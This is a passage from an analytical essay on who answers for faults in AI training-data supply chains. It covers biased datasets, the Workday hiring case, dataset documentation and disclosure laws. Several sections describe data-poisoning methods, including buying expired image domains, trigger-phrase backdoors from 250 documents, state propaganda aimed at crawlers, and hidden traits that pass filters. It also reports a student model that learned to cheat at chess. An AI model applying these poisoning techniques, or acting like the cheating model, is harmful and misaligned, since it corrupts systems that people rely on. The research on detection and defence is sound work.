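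WanJuan may meet all three standards for a developer in Beijing who wants a chatbot that follows the official line. Someone who still objects must argue that nobody should teach a chatbot one government's views in this way. That is a moral objection to the values themselves. Both the laboratory and the developer are answerable for choosing those values, even if the values are disclosed, because disclosure removes only the charge of deception.

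A developer in Bangkok who downloads WanJuan for its text on law and sport, because good Thai text is scarce, also gets the values that come with it. The developer has been warned about those values, so it should test how its chatbot discusses Taiwan. But the warning, "mainstream Chinese values", is vague, and the laboratory could say much more about what it left out. If a broker later puts WanJuan in a bundle under another name, the next buyer doesn't get even that warning, and the broker is responsible for omitting it.

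The chatbot's users never see the label. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers on the *Nature* study of state media, told Pierson and Wang that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". A reader of the *People's Daily* knows whose newspaper it is. Even if the laboratory was candid, only the developer or the deployer can tell the chatbot's users whose text it was trained on.

### How far up the chain discrimination claims have reached

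Suppose a broker sells a dataset of 300,000 past job applications that engineering firms received, each marked with whether the firm hired the applicant. The records are accurate, and a historian could use them to study who got jobs. A model trained on them to screen new applicants may score men higher because the firms preferred men, and women it rejects might want to sue the broker as well as the employer.

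*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, helps show how far such a claim might go, although Workday sold a screening tool rather than a dataset. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges, among other things, that the tools rely on biased training data.

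Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and reject everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent because it takes no part in that decision.

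The judge also considered a vendor whose tool secretly rejects graduates of historically black colleges. If the employers don't know, they haven't discriminated intentionally, and without agency liability it appears that nobody could be liable for intentional discrimination. But at that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the training data was biased. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

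Support for that legal norm has shifted during the case. In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mobley's private suit continued. The next month the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that under California law Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

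On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, which would cover race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that she will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The company says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

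The claims have therefore reached the employer's software vendor, but they may be difficult to extend to whoever supplied the training data. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, so proof of a fault in one dataset might not help an applicant scored by another feature. A broker also looks more like the spreadsheet's maker than like Workday, since no employer has asked it to reject anybody. The comparison with the hidden screen is more worrying. If the broker had quietly deleted the records of every successful applicant from a historically black college, its customers could discriminate without knowing it, and a rule about agents might not cover the broker.

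### What the buyer knows and what the seller knows

The case for making buyers responsible for slant is that only they know how the data will be used. The broker with 300,000 job applications can't tell from an order form whether the customer is a historian or a recruiter. If Gururangan and colleagues are right that no corpus suits every purpose, the broker couldn't prepare the records to suit both. Holding the broker responsible for every unsuitable use would force it to question all its customers or turn most of them away.

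This argument is persuasive when a raw archive is sold without advice, but much less so when a broker advertises the applications as ideal for training screening tools, because the broker chose that purpose.

Sellers know how the data was selected, but buyers often can't find out. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist because Common Crawl is free and C4's makers had published their scripts, though running them costs thousands of dollars. The buyer of a private dataset usually can't repeat the selection at any price. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) similarly complains that businesses that buy AI tools may have to answer for results that depend on training data they can't audit.

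But someone who knows how the data was selected may still not know the effects of that selection. Anyone could read the words on C4's blocklist, but researchers had to measure its effects to find the 42% figure. A broker several steps from the curator may not even have the list. The buyer can still learn a good deal without it. A developer who tests a model on African American English will notice that it does badly, whatever the cause.

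The Workday case shows what happens when each side keeps its knowledge to itself. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday needn't hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday also didn't have to produce the applicants' records, because customers own them under its contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data they obtained contains no ages.

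The three standards suggest a fairer division of responsibility. A seller who describes a population should answer for whether the data matches it. A buyer should answer for whether the data suits its intended use, unless the seller recommended the dataset for that use or withheld information the buyer needed to judge that. Under the legal standard, the law determines who is responsible, and *Mobley* suggests that this can include a vendor as well as its customer. The division works badly when a broker sells "high-quality web text" to a developer who wants it for a general assistant, because neither has said anything specific enough to be wrong. Each should then have to explain why they were vague, since the broker could have named its filters and the developer could have listed the people it expected to serve.

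## Manipulated data and faults that inspection misses

The research group removed posts about childbirth from the forum archive by mistake, and would presumably have restored them if told. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters records in a dataset so that a model trained on it behaves as they wish. The attacker is plainly to blame, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so people harmed by the model will turn to the curator, the broker and the developer. All three may reply, sometimes correctly, that they inspected the data and that nobody could have found anything wrong with it.

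### Links that change after curation

A dataset of image links, such as LAION-5B, is easy to tamper with because the pictures can change between curation and download. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and a new owner can put up different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M for $60. Earlier experiments had shown that a share this small could be enough to poison a model.

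The team bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted the requests for pictures without serving any. In six months they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. One suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements in place of the original pictures.

As a defence, the researchers proposed that curators publish an exact fingerprint of each picture along with its link, so that the downloading software can discard any picture that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted this. It stops the attack but also discards a lot of good data. The researchers had an original copy of a 2018 dataset with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched, presumably because websites had resized or re-saved most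 of the others. The looser fingerprints that companies use to find abuse photographs would tolerate such changes, but a skilled attacker can defeat them.

Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Developers train on regular snapshots of the site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised page permanently. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot back for a day or so and adding the volunteers' later corrections.

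### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to express poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared.

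The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned records also mattered more than their share in smaller experiments, including one that used poisoned post-training data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

Gibberish is easy to measure, but few attackers would have much use for it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also didn't try more complicated behaviour, which might take more documents to plant. Their result still shows that a curator can't dismiss a few hundred bad records among billions as harmless.

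The curator can still say that nobody could find so few poisoned posts by reading, and automatic detectors help less than their accuracy suggests. If 250 of the forum archive's twelve million posts are poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones will flag 225 poisoned posts and about 120,000 innocent ones. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) gives the same warning about detectors for the document collections that chatbots search. But at ten seconds a post, one person could read all the flagged posts in about two months, which a broker selling the archive to three customers could afford. It would be worth doing only if that person could recognise a poisoned post.

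### Propaganda written for crawlers

The best-known suspected attempt to influence training data is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, cites investigations that counted more than 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024. The network apparently published them to flood training data rather than to attract readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

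There is good evidence that some Russian operations aim to manipulate the data used to train language models. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, describe a plan for tens of thousands of clone websites whose content would also reach language models. *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked files that also point to training data as a target.

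The evidence that it works is much weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. However, each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items. The researchers couldn't test what the pages had done to a model, because the large open model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained only on text up to December 2023. They tested older propaganda instead. When given the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian propaganda site, but the model couldn't do the same for that site's articles, so a page can evidently be in the crawl without ending up in the model.

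Propaganda can change a model that trains on it. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. These documents were concentrated in the extra training, though, and a few thousand pages scattered through an ordinary crawl might have far less effect. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later found that newer commercial models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media much more often than older ones did. Ordinary state newspapers may therefore influence models more effectively than websites built for crawlers.

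Tests of how often chatbots repeat propaganda have produced very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put the figure at 5% of 416 answers, and criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The paper argues that chatbots cite Pravda mainly on subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose such subjects for its test, and found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. When Hovhannisyan and colleagues asked neutral questions about seven false stories targeting Armenia, 7.2% of the answers were direct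 propaganda, and all but one of those answers concerned a single story about celebrities.

Much of this has little to do with training data, because many chatbots search the web and can repeat pages they were never trained on. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. The researchers attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. A company can fix a retrieval problem by blocking the website. DFRLab warns that material learned in training can be removed only by retraining the model completely. That may be too pessimistic, because clean text weakened the behaviour that Souly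 and colleagues had planted.

A curator can exclude known propaganda fairly easily, whatever its effect. TildeOpen's developers dropped the Pravda network and other websites under European Union sanctions from their training data. A curator who promises reliable news but leaves such sites in can't claim they were impossible to find.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. The researchers made a teacher favour owls, used it to generate sequences of numbers, filtered the sequences, and trained a student on them. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal. A tendency to misbehave could also pass from teacher to student this way, and the effect occurred just as well when the training data was code or written-out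 reasoning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and added politicians. A version of the Qwen model that had trained on ordinary number sequences named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06% of answers. After training on sequences from a Trump-loving teacher, it named him in about 78%. Yet when the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50. The effect was uneven, however. Some animals became less popular after training on their own numbers, and one model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

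In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass from an Olmo teacher to a Qwen student. The student named these animals less often after training than before.

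More complicated traits can pass between models that share a base. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which an ordinary text dataset doesn't include. But ordinary answers without those probabilities were enough to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

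A labelling firm that uses a model to write sample answers could also pass on that model's quirks by accident, without knowing the model had any. The firm can at least tell buyers which model it used, so that they can avoid training a student model from the same base model. Buyers should expect this disclosure from any seller of machine-written data because it takes almost no effort, even though it doesn't always prevent the problem.

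### Filters that knew what to look for

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets of short, ordinary-looking answers that gave a model a hidden liking for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The liking passed between different families of models. The researchers tried to filter out the poisoned answers, including with a filter that had a full description of the attack and its target. Every filter in the main tests caught less than 6% of the poisoned answers and flagged clean answers at a similar rate.

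Removing the flagged answers made little difference. With the fully informed filter, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 66% of its answers to relevant questions about its favourite things, compared with 64% when the researchers deleted a tenth of the data at random. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered the figure only to 44%. Similar filters did work against several older attacks, catching every poisoned record.

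These experiments mostly used datasets in which every answer was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of records that were poisoned, whereas in Souly and colleagues' work it depended on the number. An outsider who slips a few posts into the forum archive would probably not produce this effect, but a supplier that writes a whole post-training dataset could. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

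Questioning the trained model worked better than inspecting the data, but it had limits. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged every evaluation of the poisoned model as suspicious, but also 30% of those of a clean one. An automated auditing program could barely tell the poisoned model from the clean one. Direct questions also did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

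Detection is improving. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can identify and block the subliminal transfer of animal preferences without making the model worse at its task. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovers a description of the hidden trait from preference data, which can pass such traits between different models. When an attacker has deleted the poisoned data, *ToxScreen* (2026) looks for evidence of the poisoning in the trained model's internal numbers. A competent developer may therefore be expected to find faults in 2027 that nobody could have found in 2025.

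Finding out which supplier a fault came from is a separate problem. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to link each answer to a tag for the dataset responsible. A developer can then trace bad behaviour to its source and make the model refuse to give such answers. The developer has to build this in during training, and the tags can be only as precise as the developer's records. If the broker has merged the forum archive and the ratings under one name, a tag for the bundle won't show which part was poisoned.

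### Whether undetectable means excusable

A developer that bought data like that used by Draganov and colleagues could argue that a duty to inspect makes sense only if inspection could have found the fault. Since no inspection would have found this one, the developer would have broken no duty, and neither would anyone who handled the data before it. Only the attacker would be responsible, and the injured people would get nothing unless someone caught the attacker.

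It is fair not to blame people for missing what no competent person could have found, because blaming them wouldn't make anyone more careful. This applies even to a developer that never opened the files. The developer was at fault for not looking, but on Feinberg's view, blame for a harm requires a fault that caused it, and looking would not have prevented this harm.

But the argument covers only inspection of the records. The developer could also have tested the trained model's answers to questions, and asked who wrote the answers in the dataset and who had access to them afterwards. If it did neither, it doesn't know that the fault was undetectable. And at least three ways of assigning responsibility don't depend on anyone recognising a poisoned record.

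**Strict responsibility** makes a party pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The developer is the natural candidate, since it earns money from the model and is the one that can test it. An injured person then doesn't have to work out which of half a dozen organisations let the manipulated data in. Strict responsibility also gives the developer a reason to pay for better detection, whereas it would benefit from leaving detection as it is if undetectable faults were excused. But a careful party may have to pay for harm it couldn't have prevented. A large developer can insure against that or raise its prices, but a research group that gives data away can do neither.

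**A duty to keep the chain of custody secure** is one that every party can meet. The term comes from police work, where officers record everyone who has held a piece of evidence so that a court can judge whether someone tampered with it. For a dataset, each holder would take a fingerprint of the files when they arrive and when they leave, log every change, and limit who can make changes. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, similarly recommends a provenance register for every dataset and checks on how suppliers manage their subcontractors. It argues that prevention is more realistic than cleaning up, because the damage often can't be repaired without retraining the model. Promises about data security in the sales contract can help enforce this duty. But even a perfect custody record shows only that nobody changed the files without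 leaving a trace, not that the files were free of poisoned data when the record began.

**Shared loss** means that everyone who earned money from the data helps pay to repair the harm, perhaps in proportion to what they earned. If the harm costs $1 million and the developer earned nine times as much as the broker, the developer pays $900,000 and the broker $100,000. This spares any one company from ruin when nobody can tell where the manipulated data entered. It also makes careful companies pay for careless ones, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Companies a few steps apart often don't know that the others exist, so sharing the loss would require a law or an industry fund.

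### The forum archive, poisoned at three points

Suppose a lender wants people in debt to borrow from it, and the insurer's helpline begins recommending the lender's very expensive loans. What each party should answer for depends largely on when someone tampered with the data.

In one version, the lender pays a man to open forty accounts on the forum, post several hundred friendly recommendations and vote them up. He does this before the crawl, so the crawler copies the posts faithfully, every later fingerprint matches, and secure custody doesn't help. The forum's host had the best chance of noticing, because it could see when the accounts were opened and how they voted, but it may not have known that anyone would train a model on the posts. The research group had only the text. The developer could have asked the model for advice about debt, and is to blame if it didn't. If it ran sensible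 tests and they found nothing, nobody in the chain is to blame. In that case, it is probably fairest for the developer to compensate the callers and recover part of the cost from the broker and the labelling firm, which also made money from the archive. The research group should pay nothing, because it made no money from the archive.

In another version, an intruder breaks into the research group's server after curation and replaces the archive with an altered copy. If the group has published the archive's fingerprint, a short string of characters, on a separate website, the broker can check its copy in minutes, even if no reader could tell the altered posts from real ones. A broker that skips this check is to blame for what follows, however well the changes were hidden. If the group kept the fingerprint only on the server, the intruder could have replaced that too, and the group is partly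 at fault. Because the group gives the archive away, there is good reason not to demand expensive security from it, but copying the fingerprint to a second website is free.

Manipulation is hardest to detect when an employee of the broker changes the labelling firm's ratings so that replies recommending the lender win. He does this before the broker takes the fingerprint that it sends to customers, so all their copies match it. Carlini and colleagues' defence would not catch this, because it assumes that the people who maintain and distribute a dataset are honest. The developer could detect the change only if the labelling firm had separately published a fingerprint of the original ratings. The broker is to blame if it neither required a second person to approve every change nor kept a log that no single employee could edit.

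If the broker did both and the employee still got around them, it may not deserve blame, but it should still pay for the loss. It hired him, gave him access and sold the data he altered. Sharing the loss would make its customers pay for a risk that only the broker could control. The broker should also warn the other two customers at once, because they have the same altered ratings and their fingerprint checks will have passed.

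## What dataset documentation commits its author to

A fingerprint can confirm that nobody has changed the forum archive since the research group published it, but a buyer who wants to know how the group chose the posts needs the group to write that down. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known proposal for documenting datasets. It borrows the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

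A datasheet for a dataset is a set of written answers to about fifty questions. They cover why the curator made the dataset, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how others can get it, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and don't want software to answer them, because they hope that curators who have to explain a choice will sometimes change it. One question is whether the cleaning could lead to unfair treatment of some group of people. If the research group had tried to answer it, someone might have checked what the blocklist was removing.

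Related proposals record somewhat different things. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, focus on the people who wrote and labelled the text, including details such as the labellers' native language. Google's *Data Cards* (2022) is a template with fixed fields, some multiple choice. It has a space for unsuitable uses, but curators enter only the ones they know about, since nobody could list them all. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet.

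All of these describe a dataset as a whole. A provenance standard would be a common format for recording the source, licence and consent behind each part of a dataset, so that this information stays attached when someone merges the dataset with others. With one, Amazon could have told investigators where its suspected abuse images came from. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argued in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that tools existed for parts of this job but no complete system did.

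### A datasheet for the forum archive

Here is a short datasheet for the archive and its ratings. The questions are abridged from Gebru and colleagues, except the last, which is about a trained model.

| Question | Answer | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did someone create the dataset? | To give language-model researchers a large collection of everyday advice | Only the research group |
| Is it a representative sample? | No. It holds 12 million of 40 million crawled posts and favours popular ones | Only the research group |
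| What did cleaning remove? | Duplicates, posts in other languages, posts without enough votes, and posts containing any word on the attached list. The group still has the discarded posts | Only the research group |
| How did people label it? | Raters marked the better of two replies to 50,000 questions, under instructions to prefer definite answers | Only the labelling firm, which is also a curator |
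| Has anyone used it already? | Two other customers have. One complained about its medical advice | Only the broker |
| How will users hear about corrections? | By email to all three customers | Only the broker |
| Are there uses to avoid? | Giving medical advice | The research group can warn, but only the developer knows its own plans |
| How does a model trained on it answer medical questions? | Nobody knows until someone tests one | Only the developer |

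No single party could complete this sheet. When the research group publishes the archive, the broker has no customers for it yet and the developer has no model. The group can truthfully write that nobody has used the archive, but that answer will be out of date after the first sale. Each holder would therefore have to add its own answers and pass on the ones it received.

The row about cleaning could have helped the customer whose pain the helpline dismissed, but only because the answer is specific. The developer would have learned nothing about childbirth if the group had written "we removed offensive posts", even though that would have been true.

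Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, propose that curators document a dataset throughout its life, as engineers document software, because they object to justifications written after the work is done. Before collecting anything, the team writes down what the data is for and what properties it needs. The team then explains in a design document how it plans to meet those requirements and which alternatives it considered. During the work, people keep a diary of why they did things, much like comments in code. Testers compare the finished dataset with the requirements and look for unforeseen harms. Finally, a maintenance plan sets out how errors will be fixed.

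The written requirements give the testers something to check. Suppose the research group had required the archive to cover medical questions about as well as the forum did. A tester could have counted posts about childbirth before and after cleaning, and the archive would have failed. Without that requirement, the tester would have no standard for judging the count. A diary entry such as "a third of the crawl is pornographic spam, so we used a word list; haven't checked what else it catches" would have taken a minute to write and would have shown the developer where to look.

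Hutchinson and colleagues designed the scheme partly to overcome Nissenbaum's barriers. Each document has a named owner, which reduces the problem of many hands, and the team treats every dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". But the whole team worked at Google, and the scheme suits a company that can appoint and pay owners. Like Thompson's overseers, these owners have no authority over the other organisations in a chain. Hutchinson and colleagues also argue that nobody should create a dataset unless they can either pay to maintain it or accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained. Applied strictly, that rule would stop many small groups from publishing the free datasets that outsiders can inspect.

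### Labels that get lost

Even good documentation doesn't help a developer who never receives it. In 2023 Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative audited the licences of finetuning datasets, looking for missing and wrong labels. They report that developers frequently used such datasets in ways the licences didn't permit. They say the problem is especially acute in collections that combine hundreds of smaller datasets, where the original provenance information often disappears. The forum archive's broker did the same on a smaller scale when it merged the archive with the ratings and renamed them.

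*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses published reports to map the datasets, websites, tests and other models that fed into each of 15 families of language models. It sorts the links into 13 kinds, such as training on a dataset or using one model to filter another's data. Altogether it records 1,161 sources and 2,778 links, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The map for Olmo 3 has 681 entries and the one for Anthropic's Claude 4 has 56, largely because the makers of closed models disclose much less.

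The Olmo map also contains a licensing problem that Olmo's developers apparently didn't notice. They had deliberately avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the restrictions in Llama's licence. But Olmo's post-training data included questions from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, whose makers had used Llama to rewrite them. Hong and colleagues call this a potential violation. Whether or not a court would agree, careful developers had checked their direct sources but missed a problem in an earlier one.

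Some training data never had a label showing where it came from. Anthropic found that Claude 4 was repeating falsehoods Claude 3 had made up, and traced them to Claude 3's writing, which Anthropic had accidentally collected from the web.

Maps like these take a lot of work to make and check, which Hong and colleagues did by hand. The maps also depend on disclosure. The researchers stopped tracing whenever they reached an unknown source, and nearly every map had unknown sources. If the developer that bought the forum archive reported only that it used "licensed third-party data", its map would end there, leaving out the research group, the labelling firm and the blocklist.

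### What the law makes developers disclose

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before offering a system to the public in the state. The law, now Civil Code section 3111, lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' size, their sources or owners, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer purchased or licensed them.

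A bare "yes" might satisfy the last of these. The list doesn't mention prices or what the seller promised about the data. It covers cleaning, but only by the developer, so the developer of the insurer's model could comply without mentioning the research group's blocklist. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset, with sample values.

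The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, points out that the law names no penalties and has no exemption for trade secrets. The state will probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with a later start for some older models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office can demand documents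 and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. The lab, an Irish research group, has since found 80 summaries, and complains in *GPAI Training Transparency* of vague and incomplete answers.

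The European form deals with purchased data more carefully than the Californian list does. It has one set of questions about data that a developer licensed from rightsholders, and another about private data from anyone else, such as "data intermediaries". The forum archive would belong in the second, because the broker doesn't represent the members who wrote the posts.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether it had private data from other parties, such as data brokers or the owners of private databases. It named no dataset or supplier, and described the data as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The answer comes close to confirming that OpenAI buys from data brokers, which the leading labs had avoided confirming, but the data could have come from database owners instead. When asked about licences from rightsholders,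 OpenAI chose "Other" and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells rightsholders to expect "detailed descriptions" of private datasets, but OpenAI's description was two sentences long.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is even more general. It covers all of OpenAI's systems together in about 250 words. It describes some data as "data that we partner with third parties to access", so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI bought the data, licensed it or got it in exchange for something else. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is also short and opens just as generally, but it at least separates licensed datasets from ones the company commissioned.

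OpenAI says in its California document that it began collecting data in about 2018. In its European form, it gives the period of its crawled data as about March 2013 to May 2026, though OpenAI didn't exist in 2013. Both dates could be right if the earlier one refers to pages that someone else had archived, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

### Reasons and trade secrets

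Disclosures like these leave out why developers chose the data, and more detail about its contents wouldn't necessarily fix that. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives people little idea of why the data is there or how they could contest it. For instance, nobody outside the leading labs knows how their crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Orr adds that existing documentation tends to present a messy process as orderly afterwards, so that decisions people might have disputed look inevitable.

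*Model Maps* offers some support for this. Of the 2,778 passages in which developers and researchers described a link, only 1,014 included a reason for it, though reasons may appear elsewhere in their publications. The reasons were often broad, such as performance, efficiency or established practice.

The forum archive supports Orr too, because a complete list of its twelve million posts wouldn't reveal that the group had used a blocklist to remove spam. But looking through a dataset's contents has caught things that no statement of reasons would have. Although LAION's curators had sensible reasons for their filters, the Stanford researchers found the abuse photographs because they had the links. Outsiders need both the reasons and the contents. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that sharing information is only the first stage of accountability. Someone must then be able to question the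 developer and impose consequences.

Developers reply that their datasets are trade secrets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) notes that companies regard details of individual datasets as competitively sensitive. OpenAI has also opposed a narrower duty to tell copyright holders whether a model's training data includes their works. Wu's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that a company representative told California lawmakers they shouldn't impose this duty on developers.

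xAI has taken the argument to court. xAI asked a federal judge to block AB 2013 on the grounds that it is unconstitutionally vague, compels the company to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally for him to rule in its favour, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He also treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American governments have more freedom to regulate than other speech.

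xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court hadn't ruled by 28 November and that developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, so a ruling wouldn't finally settle whether the law is constitutional. It could still matter beyond training data. Legal experts told Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad ruling might undermine other transparency laws.

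xAI argues in its appeal, according to Popular AI, that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to learn which data is worth having. The argument has some merit, since Google had to outbid Mercor for Spirit Airlines' data, and a developer that finds a useful, little-known archive has good reason to keep quiet about it. California answers that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, asked where the state's power to demand information would end, which is a fair question because the law leaves the list open-ended.

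Secrecy is a better argument for withholding a seller's name than for withholding every reason. A developer could disclose that it checks purchased text for gaps in medical coverage without naming the seller. Some reasons are valuable themselves, such as the recipe for a filter that makes models noticeably better, but the developer could show those to a regulator in confidence.

Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets take time and that organisations will have to change how they work to produce them. This is a heavy burden for a small research group, but it is hard to take seriously as a large company's objection to AB 2013, given that OpenAI's response to the law fits on one page.

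### When a description becomes a promise

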